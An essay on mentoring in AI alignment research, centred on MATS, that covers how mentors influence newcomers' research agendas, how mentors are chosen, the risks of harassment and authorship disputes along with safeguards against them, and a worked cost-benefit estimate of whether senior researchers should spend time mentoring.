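Ines came to alignment with her own question, whether a model's written reasoning gives any warning that it is about to cheat. Many newcomers arrive with only a general wish to make AI safer, so they take up a mentor's question.

Mentors most directly influence what new researchers work on by proposing projects. In the streams MATS advertised for summer 2026, mentors in a cybersecurity stream set the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. A stream on AI control, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they are working against their users, offered several projects but also let fellows pitch their own. Fellows in the megastream heard dozens of researchers pitch projects and had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. Fellows can find out in a week whether an experiment will run, but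 rarely whether the question matters, so most have to trust the mentor about that.

Mentors also choose people who already share their interests. The control stream, for example, preferred applicants who knew the control literature. An unsigned analysis of selection at MATS found that interpretability streams put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. References from AI safety organizations predicted selection better than other references, which favors people already known in the field.

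The methods a mentor teaches can also influence which questions a student works on. If Ines spent three months learning to train probes, she would probably start to notice questions that probes can answer and overlook ones she could answer by reading 50 of the model's solutions.

Mentors also introduce mentees to employers, who are often the mentors' own colleagues or friends. MATS says that people from the megastream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. Researchers from all three pitched projects in the megastream.

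### Did the mentor change anyone's mind?

The share of fellows who stay in their mentors' research area can overstate the mentors' influence. Suppose 40 fellows join interpretability streams, and 32 of them work on interpretability two years later. If 28 of those 32 would have done so without the program, the mentors changed the direction of only four people.

Nobody has published data on how much mentors decide what new researchers work on, though MATS may be able to estimate it. Its analysis mentions three streams that dropped out before or during selection for summer 2026. If people had already applied to those streams, some presumably ended up with mentors in other subjects for reasons unrelated to their interests. In two years, MATS could check whether they had returned to the subject they first chose. The group would be small, but this check would be more informative than asking fellows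 whether their mentor influenced them.

A program decides who gets a place by choosing the mentors, so mentors can affect what a field works on even if they never change anyone's mind. In early 2024, MATS worried that it might unintentionally steer the field, because each cohort had about 60 fellows and there were only about 500 technical safety researchers. Suppose 100 of those 500 worked on interpretability, and four cohorts of 60 then joined the field and stayed in their subjects. If half of the new people worked on interpretability, its share would rise from 20% to 30%. If a third did, it would rise to 24%. The program's effect would be smaller if many of the fellows would have joined the field anyway.

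### Who chooses the mentors?

For Winter 2023-24, MATS's executives chose the mentors. They considered how much each mentor's research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what experts they trusted thought of it, and what the mentor would do without the program's support. They also wanted the agendas to vary, so that some would succeed even if others failed. Yet 52% of the end-of-program presentations featured interpretability research.

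MATS decided that this was too much. It planned to reduce interpretability from 44% of fellows' research to 35% the following summer, and to raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%. (The 44% is lower than the 52%, probably because some presentations used interpretability in a project that MATS counted under another subject.) It also wanted more governance mentors, but only seven of the 25 governance researchers it approached for its next two programs expressed interest. According to MATS, at least four of the 40 mentors in the Summer 2024 cohort were governance mentors.

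For Winter 2024-25, MATS introduced what it calls a "chain of trust", in which people at each stage choose those at the next:

1. Staff listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30. Twelve were available, from nonprofits, company safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers.
2. The advisors rated the 87 people who had applied to mentor, mostly those in their own areas. All but one applicant got at least three ratings, and the median was four.
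3. Besides applicants above its usual cut-off of 7 out of 10, MATS accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly to offset biases the advisors might share. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' ratings.
4. MATS decided how many fellows each mentor could take. It relied on the advisors' recommendations and, for returning mentors, on ratings from former fellows and research managers.
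5. The mentors chose their fellows, who often chose their own projects.

This lets an organization make reasonable choices in subjects its staff don't know well. But experts tend to think their own subject is important, so they may be better at judging which interpretability researcher is best than whether the field needs another one. That doesn't seem to have inflated interpretability's share here, since MATS accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied and relatively many of the applicants from evaluations and from oversight and control. The next step partly reversed this, because interpretability mentors got more fellows each than the average mentor did, giving interpretability a larger share of the fellows than of the mentors.

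A commenter on the post asked MATS to publish its advisors' names, saying that facts like how many had worked at a frontier lab didn't help him judge the process. The post had already explained that MATS couldn't share some details, such as what a particular advisor had said about an applicant. MATS could name its advisors without revealing those comments, although some advisors might be less frank if rejected applicants knew who they were.

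The closest thing to a recent breakdown is the summer 2026 selection data, in which MATS counts the broad tracks people chose when they first applied. Many chose more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Track | Share of 2,203 applicants | Share of 126 people offered places |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 76% | 85% |
| Theory | 31% | 29% |
| Technical governance | 17% | 16% |
| Policy and strategy | 20% | 13% |
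| Compute infrastructure | 13% | 5% |

The people who got offers had interests fairly similar to those of the applicants, so selection by mentors changed the mix less than one might expect, at least at the level of whole tracks. But applicants may have chosen their tracks after looking at who was mentoring, in which case mentors influenced the mix before reading any applications. The table also can't show whether interpretability is still dominant, because most of it falls under the empirical track along with control and many other subjects.

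### How agendas change as they are passed on

Some research agendas in alignment have already passed through several generations. Neel Nanda worked on interpretability under Chris Olah at Anthropic before he joined Google DeepMind, and he has since worked with about 60 MATS fellows. One of them, Arthur Conmy, now leads his own stream.

The agenda changed from one mentor to the next. Olah is best known for trying to reverse-engineer neural networks by working out what their individual parts do and how they fit together. Nanda now starts with a safety problem and uses whatever method helps, which may be as simple as reading a model's written reasoning and carefully editing it. Conmy's stream compares interpretability techniques with other methods, so his fellows might find that a technique their mentor's mentor taught isn't worth using.

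Alex Turner's work with MATS fellows changed even more. According to his shard theory, training gives a system many separate influences on its decisions, each active in certain situations, rather than a single goal. With several fellows, he studied a small network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. They could make it largely ignore the cheese by altering its internal activity. He and his collaborators then used a similar method to steer what a language model wrote. Many researchers have since used steering, which doesn't require believing in shard theory. Lisa Thiergart, a MATS alumna who helped develop the language model version, later moved to technical governance at MIRI.

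These examples are easy to trace because the people in them became well known, so they might overstate how often mentees adapt an agenda and do well. Someone who disliked her mentor's agenda and left research would be much harder to find. A list of what all 60 of Nanda's fellows work on now would be better evidence.

### Scientists who moved away from their mentors

Older sciences have enough records to show how people fared after moving away from a mentor's work. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly neuroscientists, who each had a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. They compared the wording of each person's abstracts with that of both mentors' abstracts, leaving out papers the person wrote with either mentor. People were more likely to stay in academia and train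 someone themselves if their two mentors' work differed and their own resembled both.

Liénard and colleagues conclude that combining ideas from different mentors helps, but their fuller statistical model supports only part of this. Having dissimilar mentors and resembling the postdoctoral mentor still helped, but they dropped resemblance to the doctoral mentor because it didn't improve the predictions. Some of these scientists may have succeeded by moving into a new subject rather than by combining two. Combining two subjects is also hard, so people who manage it might have done well with any mentors. That difficulty may also explain why Wuestman and colleagues found such mixed results for supervisors with different expertise.

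*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured how far apart mentors' and mentees' papers were in topic, using about 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. Mentees whose topics were moderately far from their mentors' had more citations over their careers than those who stayed very close or moved very far away.

The most cited mentees often began with one of their mentor's secondary topics and later added topics of their own. Over half of all mentees were cited less than their mentor in both the mentor's main and secondary topics. In chemistry, about 37% were cited more than their mentor in the secondary topics alone, compared with about 1% in the main topics alone. This gap is less surprising given that a main topic is by definition one on which the mentor has published a lot, so a mentee has more papers to compete with.

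Xing and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't count people who tried to become independent early and then left science. Their main comparisons cover only people with careers of 30 years or more. If early independence is risky, their results make it look safer than it is.

Still, a mentor's secondary topic seems a sensible place to start. If Ines's mentor works mainly on probes but has written one paper on models' written reasoning, he knows enough to help her with that topic but hasn't already answered its easy questions.

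Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022), in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, answer their own question with yes, the sooner the better. They divided 3,401 computer scientists into three groups by how often they published with their advisor after graduating:

| After the doctorate | Number of people | Papers written with the advisor during the doctorate | Average citations five years after graduating |
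|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped almost at once | 1,950 | 49% | 2,311 |
| Stopped gradually | 1,155 | 61% | 1,924 |
| Kept collaborating | 296 | 69% | 1,622 |

The people who stopped publishing with their advisors at once had significantly more citations than either of the other groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other. But the people who stopped at once had already written more papers without their advisors as students. Somebody with many ideas and collaborators will publish less with her advisor and get more citations, so she could do well even if the break didn't help her. Rosenfeld and Maksimov point out that the advisors of people who stopped at once and those of people who stopped gradually had similar records, but this doesn't show that the students were equally independent.

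Co-authorship is also an imperfect measure of agreement. Ines could stop publishing with her mentor and still spend ten years on his question, or write with him every year about her own. In the study by Xing and colleagues, mentees who shared more collaborators with their mentor tended to have more impact, even though those who co-authored heavily with the mentor tended to have less, so a mentor's contacts may help a mentee become independent of the mentor.

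### What happens when a leading scientist is gone

All of these comparisons are hard to interpret because mentees choose whether to leave their mentors. A leading scientist's death, which mentees don't choose, is closer to an experiment. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 leading life scientists who died while still active, comparing the narrow fields they had worked in with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive.

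After the deaths, the scientists' former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the affected fields than expected. People who had never worked with them published 8.6% more, and within five years their increase had offset the whole decline. Most of the growth came from people outside the field rather than from rivals within it. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to be among the most cited.

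Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge the leading scientists. The scientists don't seem to have kept them away by controlling grants or journals. After a leading scientist died, fewer outsiders entered fields where researchers were closely connected or where the scientist's collaborators had influence over funding and publication.

Alignment resembles those fields in some ways, since it relies heavily on reputation and on a few funders. A newcomer with an unusual approach might reasonably decide not to compete with an agenda that has a famous leader, 20 former mentees and a friendly donor. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure. Alignment is also growing quickly, and its best-known researchers often change agendas, as Nanda and Turner did, so outsiders may not have to wait for anyone to leave.

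### Learning from a mentor or deferring to him

Beginners have good reasons to take on a mentor's agenda. They are less likely to choose a worthless question, and they can use other people's code, data and failed experiments. People working on related questions can also check each other's results. If each of them started a separate agenda, the field might produce promising first papers that nobody follows up.

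Mentees who follow the same mentor into a subject risk all inheriting the same assumption. If models stopped writing out their reasoning, for instance, everyone who had followed the same mentor into studying that reasoning would have to start again at about the same time. This is a stronger reason for a program to vary its mentors than for each mentee to reject her own.

People also disagree about whether programs steer too many mentees to frontier labs. When MATS asked its Winter 2023-24 fellows which organizations they wanted at a career fair, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the three most popular. Critics can say that MATS caused this by choosing so many mentors who work on the labs' specialties. Defenders can reply that the labs have some of the best teams in those subjects, and that some experiments need access to the newest models. Both may be right, since fellows who want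 to work at a lab will also choose the research that labs hire for. A program could at least make sure fellows hear from mentors who left a lab or decided not to join one.

A mentee can let her mentor choose the next three months' work without adopting his view of what matters most. Before she starts, Ines could write down which question she would choose on her own, then ask her mentor which assumptions his agenda depends on and what evidence would make him give it up. If he says he would stop working on models' written reasoning once they could cheat without mentioning it there, she can watch for that evidence. She may notice it before he does, because he has put far more work into the subject than she has. At the end of the project, she can reread her original question and consider whether he gave her good reasons to drop it or she simply stopped thinking about it.

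Applicants also have some say in matching. For Winter 2027, MATS uses both applicants' rankings of streams and mentors' rankings of applicants, so Ines could rank a mentor with a different agenda first if all her work so far had been of one kind.

Leaving an agenda later can be hard because a mentor's reference counts most with people who know him, and many of them will work on the same questions. Ines can make leaving easier by telling her mentor early that she is interested in something else and asking him which of the people who disagree with him he respects.

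## How can mentoring relationships cause harm, and what protects mentees?

A mentee may need her mentor's recommendation even after they have fallen out badly. Employers interviewed by MATS in late 2025 relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted. They found these more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Newcomers have rarely worked with their potential employers, so they depend on endorsements.

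A bad reference does more damage in a small field. Suppose Ines applies to eight organizations and, with a good reference, has a 20% chance at each. Her chance of getting at least one offer is 83%. If a lukewarm reference cuts her chance at each to 5%, her chance of getting any offer falls to 34%. In a field with 40 suitable employers, she could raise that to 87% by applying to all of them, but alignment may not have that many. The calculation also assumes that employers decide independently, but they may ask each other about her.

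In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 4.4% of the 296 applicants who had a referee from an industry other than AI, compared with 9.2% of other applicants. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* follows 86 fellows from the Winter 2025-26 cohort. Mentors later gave the 32 who had a referee from an AI safety organization an average of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 an average of 7.31. Referee type added nothing to a prediction based on MATS's own review scores. But this second analysis covers only people who were admitted, and those without a well-placed referee may have needed to be stronger in other ways. Neither analysis considers what the referees wrote, so neither shows how much a bad reference hurts or whether bad references are accurate.

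Mentees often depend on their mentors for more than guidance. The National Academies' *Sexual Harassment of Women* (2018), a review of research on American universities, warns that a student's project, funding and career advice often all depend on one advisor. A MATS fellow needs her mentor's endorsement for an extension worth up to a year of income. MATS also provides her housing and meals, so leaving early could mean looking for a home as well as a job.

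Foreign mentees may have to worry about visas. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, an advertisement for the program, offers London as a fallback for people who can't get a US visa. A doctoral student or employee can be in a harder position, because losing her post may mean losing the right to stay in the country.

### From neglect to harassment

Neglect is the mildest harm and probably the most common. About half of the doctoral students in a survey by Nature (2025) said their supervisor spent less than an hour a week with them. Of these students, 69% were at least moderately satisfied with their PhD, compared with about 82% of those who had more time. The shorter meeting time may not be the cause, since supervisors may also avoid students they get on badly with. A capable student may also need only an hour a fortnight. But in a 12-week program with weekly meetings, a mentor who cancels three has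 withdrawn a quarter of their guidance.

A mentor can also take credit for a mentee's work, by putting his name first on her paper or presenting her idea as his own. This is hard to prove when the idea came out of a conversation between them.

Overwork is a more visible harm. Chemistry World reported that roughly a quarter of the students in Nature's 2019 survey worked 51 to 60 hours a week, some presumably by choice. But a mentor who believes that dangerous AI is a few years away can make taking a weekend off feel irresponsible, and a mentee who shares his belief will find it hard to object. He can use the same argument to keep her on a project she should leave, when he mostly needs someone to run his experiments.

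Researchers have measured bullying and harassment more often than these other harms. Besides Nature's surveys, the table below draws on *PhD Life* (2020) from the British education think tank HEPI, Schleunes's *Scientists Report Stress, Bullying, and Harassment in New Survey*, and official Dutch figures in Erasmus Magazine's *Nearly half of female PhD candidates experience inappropriate behaviour*. Inside Higher Ed covered Nature's 2019 results.

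| Source | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Inside Higher Ed | Doctoral students, 2019 | 21% experienced bullying, 48% of them by their supervisor |
| Nature | Doctoral students, 2025 | 43% experienced discrimination or harassment; about four in ten bullying cases involved the supervisor |
| HEPI | UK doctoral students | 25% experienced bullying |
| Schleunes | Over 4,000 researchers | 43% experienced bullying or harassment |
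| Erasmus Magazine | People with recent Dutch doctorates | 44% of women and 26% of men experienced inappropriate behavior |

Nature's later percentage also covers discrimination and other harassment, so the two percentages don't show that mistreatment doubled. The 2019 figures imply that about one respondent in ten had experienced bullying by a supervisor. Asia Research News' *Nature PhD survey puts spotlight on mental health, harassment and student debt* (2019) reports over 6,300 respondents in 2019, and *Nature has a lovely, open-source annual graduate survey* reports 3,785 in 2025. Respondents to both surveys chose to take part. People with complaints may be more likely to answer, though some of the worst treated will have left before the survey reached them.

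The National Academies cite a survey of 525 graduate students in which 38% of women and 23% of men reported sexual harassment by faculty or staff. The definition is broad. Of the experiences reported, 59% involved sexist or sexually offensive language, gestures or pictures, and 3.5% involved bribes or threats.

Response rates also matter for a similar survey at Penn State, which was answered by 1,637 of 4,000 graduate and law students (41%) and 411 of 889 students at the medical college (46%). Almost half of the women who responded from the medical college reported some harassment. Even if none of the women who didn't respond had been harassed, the true share of women at the college would be over 20%, provided that women were as likely to answer as men. Engineering is closer to alignment than medicine is, and the American Geosciences Institute (2018) gives a figure of 27% for women studying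 engineering in a University of Texas survey.

### What is known about alignment

Nobody seems to have published a rate of bullying or harassment in alignment mentoring. University figures are a poor substitute, since many alignment mentees work with their mentors for only a few months, and some meet them only on video calls.

The best-known press reports concern effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied the alignment field with many researchers and much of its funding. In February 2023, TIME reported that seven women connected to the movement alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. One man described in the article denied the allegations against him. Many of the women wanted to remain anonymous because a small number of people and organizations control the best jobs. One said an influential man, whose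 role included steering promising students toward such jobs, had arranged an interview for her abroad, expected her to stay in his home, and made a sexual remark when she arrived.

An employee who handled such complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement, told TIME that she had received about 20 a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She questioned whether the movement was to blame, since sexual misconduct happens everywhere. The number of complaints can't settle this, because nobody knows how many people could have complained or how many kept quiet. Another person responded to one paragraph of the article with *A statement and an apology* (2023), and wrote about blind spots over attraction and power, hoping others would avoid causing similar harm.

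In February 2026, a former CEA employee published *CEA's response to sexual harassment*. By her account, a colleague sent senior staff a document containing sexualized and very personal material about her, and those staff did nothing to protect her for about nine months. Two outside reviews found this was harassment, and the second also found that CEA had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. After she appealed, the chief executive apologized in writing, the colleague left, and CEA hired an experienced HR manager and adopted a new policy.

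The two people were colleagues, not mentor and mentee. But several recipients of the document were people staff were supposed to report harassment to, and CEA had already updated its policy after an earlier case. A mentee with a complaint could face the same problem if the people handling it don't recognize what they are reading.

In October 2026, she and two others began collecting confidential reports about AI safety. In *Discrimination in AI safety* (2026), they say they have heard many firsthand accounts of missing or ineffective reporting systems, and they plan to ask funders to require minimum standards from the organizations they support. The reports may reveal a lot about how complaint processes fail, but they can't show how common these problems are because people choose whether to come forward. Measuring that would require someone outside the programs to survey every fellow in a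 few past cohorts.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Writing down expectations takes very little effort. UC San Diego's *Program in Materials Science and Engineering (MATS) Mentoring Standards*, which are unrelated to the AI safety program of the same acronym, cover communication, timely feedback and a safe research environment, but deliberately leave room for different styles. An alignment mentor and mentee could agree on a page about meetings, working hours, authorship, and what happens if either wants to stop. But the mentee usually has to point out that her mentor has broken the agreement, and she has the most to lose by doing so. It would help if the program asked both of them about the agreement halfway through.

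Someone has to apply authorship rules. Under the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *Procedures for Dispute Resolution*, a student's thesis committee hears both sides of a scientific dispute and decides it. Complaints of bullying and harassment go to other contacts, and there is an anonymous hotline. A fellow on a 12-week program has no thesis committee, but the program could name two researchers from outside her stream to hear and decide these disputes.

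A second mentor can give the mentee another opinion and, more importantly, another reference, though this works less well if the second mentor is the first's employee or close friend. A mentee can also take problems to a research manager, who usually hears about them early but may report to the mentor and have a say in the mentee's extension. The manager's employer also needs well-known mentors to attract applicants, so the manager may feel pressure to treat a serious complaint as a personality clash.

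Mentees should be able to complain to someone who doesn't depend on the mentor or on the program's success. The Math Alliance (2022), which connects mathematics students with mentors, has written procedures for reporting incidents. Such procedures help only if people trust them and someone enforces them. In Nature's 2025 survey, only 28% of affected students felt able to report what had happened without fear of reprisal. The National Academies describe a follow-up study, based on 26 interviews, in which scientists reported harassment both at field sites without rules and at sites where nobody enforced the rules.

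Separate organizations can also miss a pattern of mistreatment. People who complained about harassment at Oxford and Cambridge say the universities' many independent parts sometimes failed to share concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Cambridge's King's College opens culture review after harassment allegations*. Alignment programs share mentors, so they could easily have the same problem. Suppose a mentor mistreats three mentees and each has a 28% chance of reporting it. There is a 63% chance that at least one will, but only a 19% chance that two or more will. If the three are in different programs that don't share complaints, no program will see more than one. Sharing every complaint would be unfair to mentors who did nothing wrong, but programs could share the findings of completed investigations.

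Conflict-of-interest rules can forbid mentors from dating mentees, housing them or voting on their funding. These rules rely on people disclosing their relationships, which is awkward in a community where many live and socialize together. The rules should also cover whoever handles complaints. TIME describes a woman who advised both sides about a claim of sexual coercion while she was romantically involved with the accused man. She said she hadn't considered it a formal mediation.

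The right to change mentors without losing money or housing would reduce a mentor's power more directly than most of these rules. But every other mentor in the subject may be too busy, and a fellow who changes in week eight has only a month left to earn a new reference. A program could guarantee her stipend through the change and let her finish under a research manager and an outside advisor. Before accepting, applicants can ask whether a program does this, and request its conduct policy and the name of the person who handles complaints about mentors. A host company's complaints procedure may not cover fellows it doesn't employ, so they can ask about that too.

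Some of the employers MATS interviewed wanted every fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would make it harder for a mentor to harm a fellow with vague, faint praise. But every employer the fellow applied to would see an unfair score, so fellows should be able to read their evaluations and add a reply.

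### When the mentor wants to be first author

Suppose Ines's study of cheating is nearly ready to submit. She came up with the question, wrote the code, ran the 10,000 continuations and drafted most of the paper. Her mentor persuaded her to run that experiment instead of the one she would have chosen, and he rewrote the introduction. Two weeks before the deadline, he says he should be first author because the design was his. He has also agreed to recommend her to three employers, and he has friends at two of them.

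In machine learning, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and the senior researcher who guided it often goes last. By that convention, Ines has the better claim. But her mentor made a real contribution, and a neutral person might suggest joint first authorship.

She should begin by listing what each of them did, using the code history and their messages, and be generous about his part. Then she can write to him:

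> I'd like us to settle the author order before we submit. Here is my list of what each of us did. Based on that, I think I should be first and you last. Have I missed anything? If we still disagree on Thursday, could we ask someone outside the stream?

This gives him a chance to correct the list and brings in a third person before either of them has made a complaint. If he refuses, she can ask her research manager how the program settles such disputes, and ask the manager not to pass on what she says without her consent. Whoever decides shouldn't be collaborating with her mentor or trying to recruit him for the next cohort. Ines should also check whether the conference allows changes to the author order after submission.

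Meanwhile, she needs evidence of her work from people other than him. A co-mentor who read her code could write a reference, and her research manager could confirm what she did each week. If her mentor rated her highly halfway through, a sudden loss of enthusiasm from him will look suspicious. She can also ask him whether he can still recommend her strongly, and name another reference if he hesitates. An employer who knows him may call him anyway.

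If he says that his reference depends on the author order, Ines should write down his words and report them through the independent channel. He would be using the reference as a threat, and an agreement about authorship wouldn't deal with that.

Ines might still accept being second author. That could be sensible if a poor reference would cut her chance of a job from 83% to 34%. A statement of contributions in the paper would at least record that she ran the experiments. The program shouldn't assume the order was fair because she accepted it. It could ask every mentor and mentee to propose an author order in week four and again before submission, so that Ines wouldn't have to raise the issue herself.

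## Should senior alignment researchers spend their time mentoring?

Senior researchers usually mentor in time they would otherwise spend on their own research. When MATS asked its Winter 2023-24 mentors what the downsides of taking one more fellow would have been, 95% said it would have slowed their own projects, and 20% said it would also have taken time from the fellows they already had. In answer to a separate question, 74% said mentoring had cut into projects they were already pursuing outside the program.

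Judging from the percentages, about 20 people answered the MATS survey, and all of them had already agreed to mentor. Researchers who would have lost the most by mentoring had presumably declined and so weren't surveyed. The results therefore probably understate how much the rest of the field would lose by mentoring.

The benefits mentors most often mentioned were helping new researchers, learning to mentor, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. But far fewer than expected found that mentoring had advanced their own agenda. MATS attributes this to first-time mentors hoping for more than anyone could do in ten weeks. Mentors reported an average improvement of 18% in their mentoring ability, though it's hard to know what 18% means here. One mentor was more specific, and planned to take two or three interns the next summer instead of one or two.

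### When does mentoring repay its cost?

In *What is the right ratio between mentorship and direct work*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) asked whether anyone had studied this choice in detail. None of the replies contained a worked estimate, but Ben Snodin suggested a rough calculation. He would add the benefits to the mentor's and mentee's careers, scaling the mentee's by her expected impact relative to the mentor's, and subtract the value of the mentor's time.

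Here is a simpler version with numbers. Suppose Ines takes up 60 hours of her mentor's time over 12 weeks, including the time he spends choosing her, reading her drafts and getting back into his own work after meetings. Suppose also that an hour of his research is worth three hours of a new researcher's, and that a researcher works 1,800 hours a year. Then

break-even chance = hours spent × relative value of a senior hour / hours in a researcher-year = 60 × 3 / 1,800 = 10%

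Mentoring Ines is worth the time if it raises the chance of one extra researcher-year by more than 10 percentage points. An extra year is one the field wouldn't have had without him. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| As above | 10 percentage points |
| Ines takes 12 hours | 2 |
| Ines takes 120 hours | 20 |
| A senior hour is worth 10 of a new researcher's | 33 |
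| Only half of the 60 hours would have gone to research | 5 |
| Success means three extra years instead of one | 3.3 |

Sixty hours is probably too high for many mentors. In Winter 2023-24, fellows reported a median of two hours a week with their mentor and a mean of three, which comes to 20 to 30 hours over ten weeks. According to *what i like about mats and research management*, the default is a 30-minute weekly meeting about research, or six hours over 12 weeks, and the research manager handles nearly everything else. But a mentor who spends ten minutes on each of 40 applications also spends almost seven hours before the program starts.

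The value of a senior hour is harder to estimate. MATS asked people what research management was worth to them and how many productive hours it had saved. Their answers implied that mentors valued an hour at $690 and fellows at $160. That ratio of 4.3 would raise the break-even point to 14 points, though some of the gap may only reflect mentors' higher pay. The ratio could be far higher for someone with very rare skills. At a ratio of 30, a mentor would have to be certain of adding a full year to break even.

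Mentoring may also use hours that would never have gone to research. Amber Dawn, in a reply to Hobbhahn, pointed out that many people can do only two to five hours of hard thinking a day, and suggested that they could mentor during the rest of the day. A call at four in the afternoon might take very little away from research. Snodin noted, however, that another regular meeting can be very disruptive for someone who otherwise has long stretches free to concentrate.

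Two further benefits might lower the break-even point:

- Ines might help with her mentor's projects. If a quarter of her 480 hours goes to work he needs, she gives back 120 of the 180 new-researcher hours she cost, and the break-even point falls to 3.3 points. This counts only if she would otherwise have done something less useful.
- Ines might become a mentor herself. This matters less than it seems, because her mentees will cost time too. If they cost and gain as much as she did, a sum that comes out at zero for Ines will also come out at zero for them.

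When mentoring Ines does produce a gain, later generations multiply it. If mentoring her leads to *g* extra mentees in the next generation, with *g* below 1, and each of those leads to *g* more, then

total gain = gain from Ines / (1 − g)

With *g* at 0.1, the total is 11% larger than the gain from Ines alone, and with *g* at 0.5 it is twice as large. A loss grows by the same factor. The later generations help most if Ines starts mentoring while her own time is not yet very valuable.

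Nobody knows whether mentoring usually adds 10 percentage points. MATS reports that 75% of its earlier alumni work in the field. If 65% would have done so anyway, the program as a whole adds 10 points, and a mentor who deserves half of the credit breaks even once those additional people have stayed for two years. But 65% is a guess, and if the true figure is 74%, they would have to stay for 20 years. This calculation also leaves out the cost of stipends, computing and housing, which a donor would have to include.

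A mentor should also ask who would have guided the mentee otherwise. One Winter 2023-24 mentor assumed that without them, two fewer people would have done this kind of fellowship. That may be too generous, because MATS had less money that winter than it needed to fill all the places its mentors wanted, and it could probably have given those two places to other mentors. In that case the mentor added only the difference between their guidance and another mentor's.

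### The case for mentoring

Neel Nanda makes the case for mentoring most enthusiastically. In 2023 he told The Inside View that two hours of his time per project each week was producing good research, and called mentoring "such a good deal". He was also learning to lead a team and come up with ideas for other people, which he expected to need at Google DeepMind. Two years later, while running a team there, he told 80,000 Hours that he could have much more impact by making 10 to 20 other researchers better.

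The calculation favors mentoring for someone as efficient at it as he is. His current system takes about nine hours per mentee over 12 weeks. At that rate, the roughly 50 people he had mentored by 2025 would have taken 450 hours. If a senior hour is worth three of a new researcher's, he would have had to add nine months of one new researcher's work in total to make up for that time, or two and a half years if it is worth ten. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, thought seven of the 50 were doing important work at frontier AI companies. Even if six of them would have done so without his mentoring, the seventh's work could make up for all of those hours.

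These hours exclude the online training phase and the extra help he gives with papers, so his total is higher. The MATS page for his current stream, *Neel Nanda*, says jokingly that he has spent "far too much time" on fellows, then says he is excited to take more.

Nanda also has advantages that most senior researchers don't. Many strong people apply to work with him, and he watches them do research before choosing. He thinks being very extroverted may be his "superpower", since it lets him talk to nine mentees in the evenings for fun. The same calls would leave an introvert who needs quiet evenings with less energy for hard thinking the next day.

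Evan Hubinger, the first MATS mentor, mentored during working hours instead. By Nanda's account, he was willing to mentor seven people and spend his Fridays on it. If a Friday is eight hours, each mentee would take about 14 hours over 12 weeks, and the break-even would be 2.3 points. A fixed day also leaves the other four workdays free of mentoring calls.

### Reasons to decline

Researchers who decline to mentor have less reason to explain themselves in public than those recruiting mentees, so published opinions probably lean toward mentoring. But even Nanda says that managing people is a very different skill from research, and that the most famous doctoral supervisors are often the worst, because they are busy or impatient with students. A brilliant researcher who dislikes explaining things may do more good by writing another paper.

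A more junior researcher may also be a better choice of mentor. Nanda advises people looking for mentorship to write to somebody more junior than him, such as someone who joined his team in the last six months. They have more time and still know a lot that a newcomer doesn't. If an hour of a junior mentor's time is worth half as much as a senior's and the advice is nearly as good, the junior mentor should take the mentee. The senior could still help with the few decisions that need unusual judgment, such as whether a research question is worth three months of work.

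Declining to mentor is also better than mentoring badly. One Winter 2023-24 fellow, who worked remotely, met their mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week toward the end, mostly to report progress, and got almost no help with the project on Slack. Another didn't realize soon enough that one of their mentors wanted them to write code rather than ask about the larger purpose. If poor guidance wastes half of a mentee's 480 hours, the loss is 240 hours, more than the 180 that the mentor's own time was worth in the original example, and the mentee may also have turned down a better mentor.

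The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 had a similar concern about senior staff taking on too many juniors. A researcher who can guide two people well may be right to refuse a third, even an excellent one.

Some people's research is too valuable to interrupt for mentoring. Suppose only three people understand a safety technique well enough to fix it, and a company needs the fix before its next release. One of them might reasonably refuse all mentoring until the release. But the field would have a problem if nobody else ever learned the technique, and more research by those three wouldn't solve it, so the same researcher might have good reason to train a fourth person afterwards.

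### What changes if AI does junior research

The interviewed employers expected that within two to five years there would be less demand for juniors who carry out technical work, and more for people with research taste, strategic judgment and the ability to direct AI systems. In a reply to a comment, the report's author said labs still wanted people who could quickly run experiments, but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills in a few years. MATS hadn't formally checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up.

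OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do clearly specified jobs under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI made these measurements itself and calls them preliminary.

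This could make mentoring less worthwhile. If Ines spends 12 weeks learning to run experiments that an agent can run, the field gains little from her next year of work. Her mentor also needs her help less. Hobbhahn had asked whether senior people could hand simple tasks to mentees, and Snodin replied that this was surprisingly hard even then. An agent can now do many of those tasks overnight. An hour of the mentor's own work may also be worth more. The employers found senior engineers much better at using AI tools, because juniors often accepted badly designed code that somebody later had to rewrite. If agents triple a senior's output and only double a junior's, the ratio in the original example rises from 3 to 4.5, and the break-even point from 10 to 15 points.

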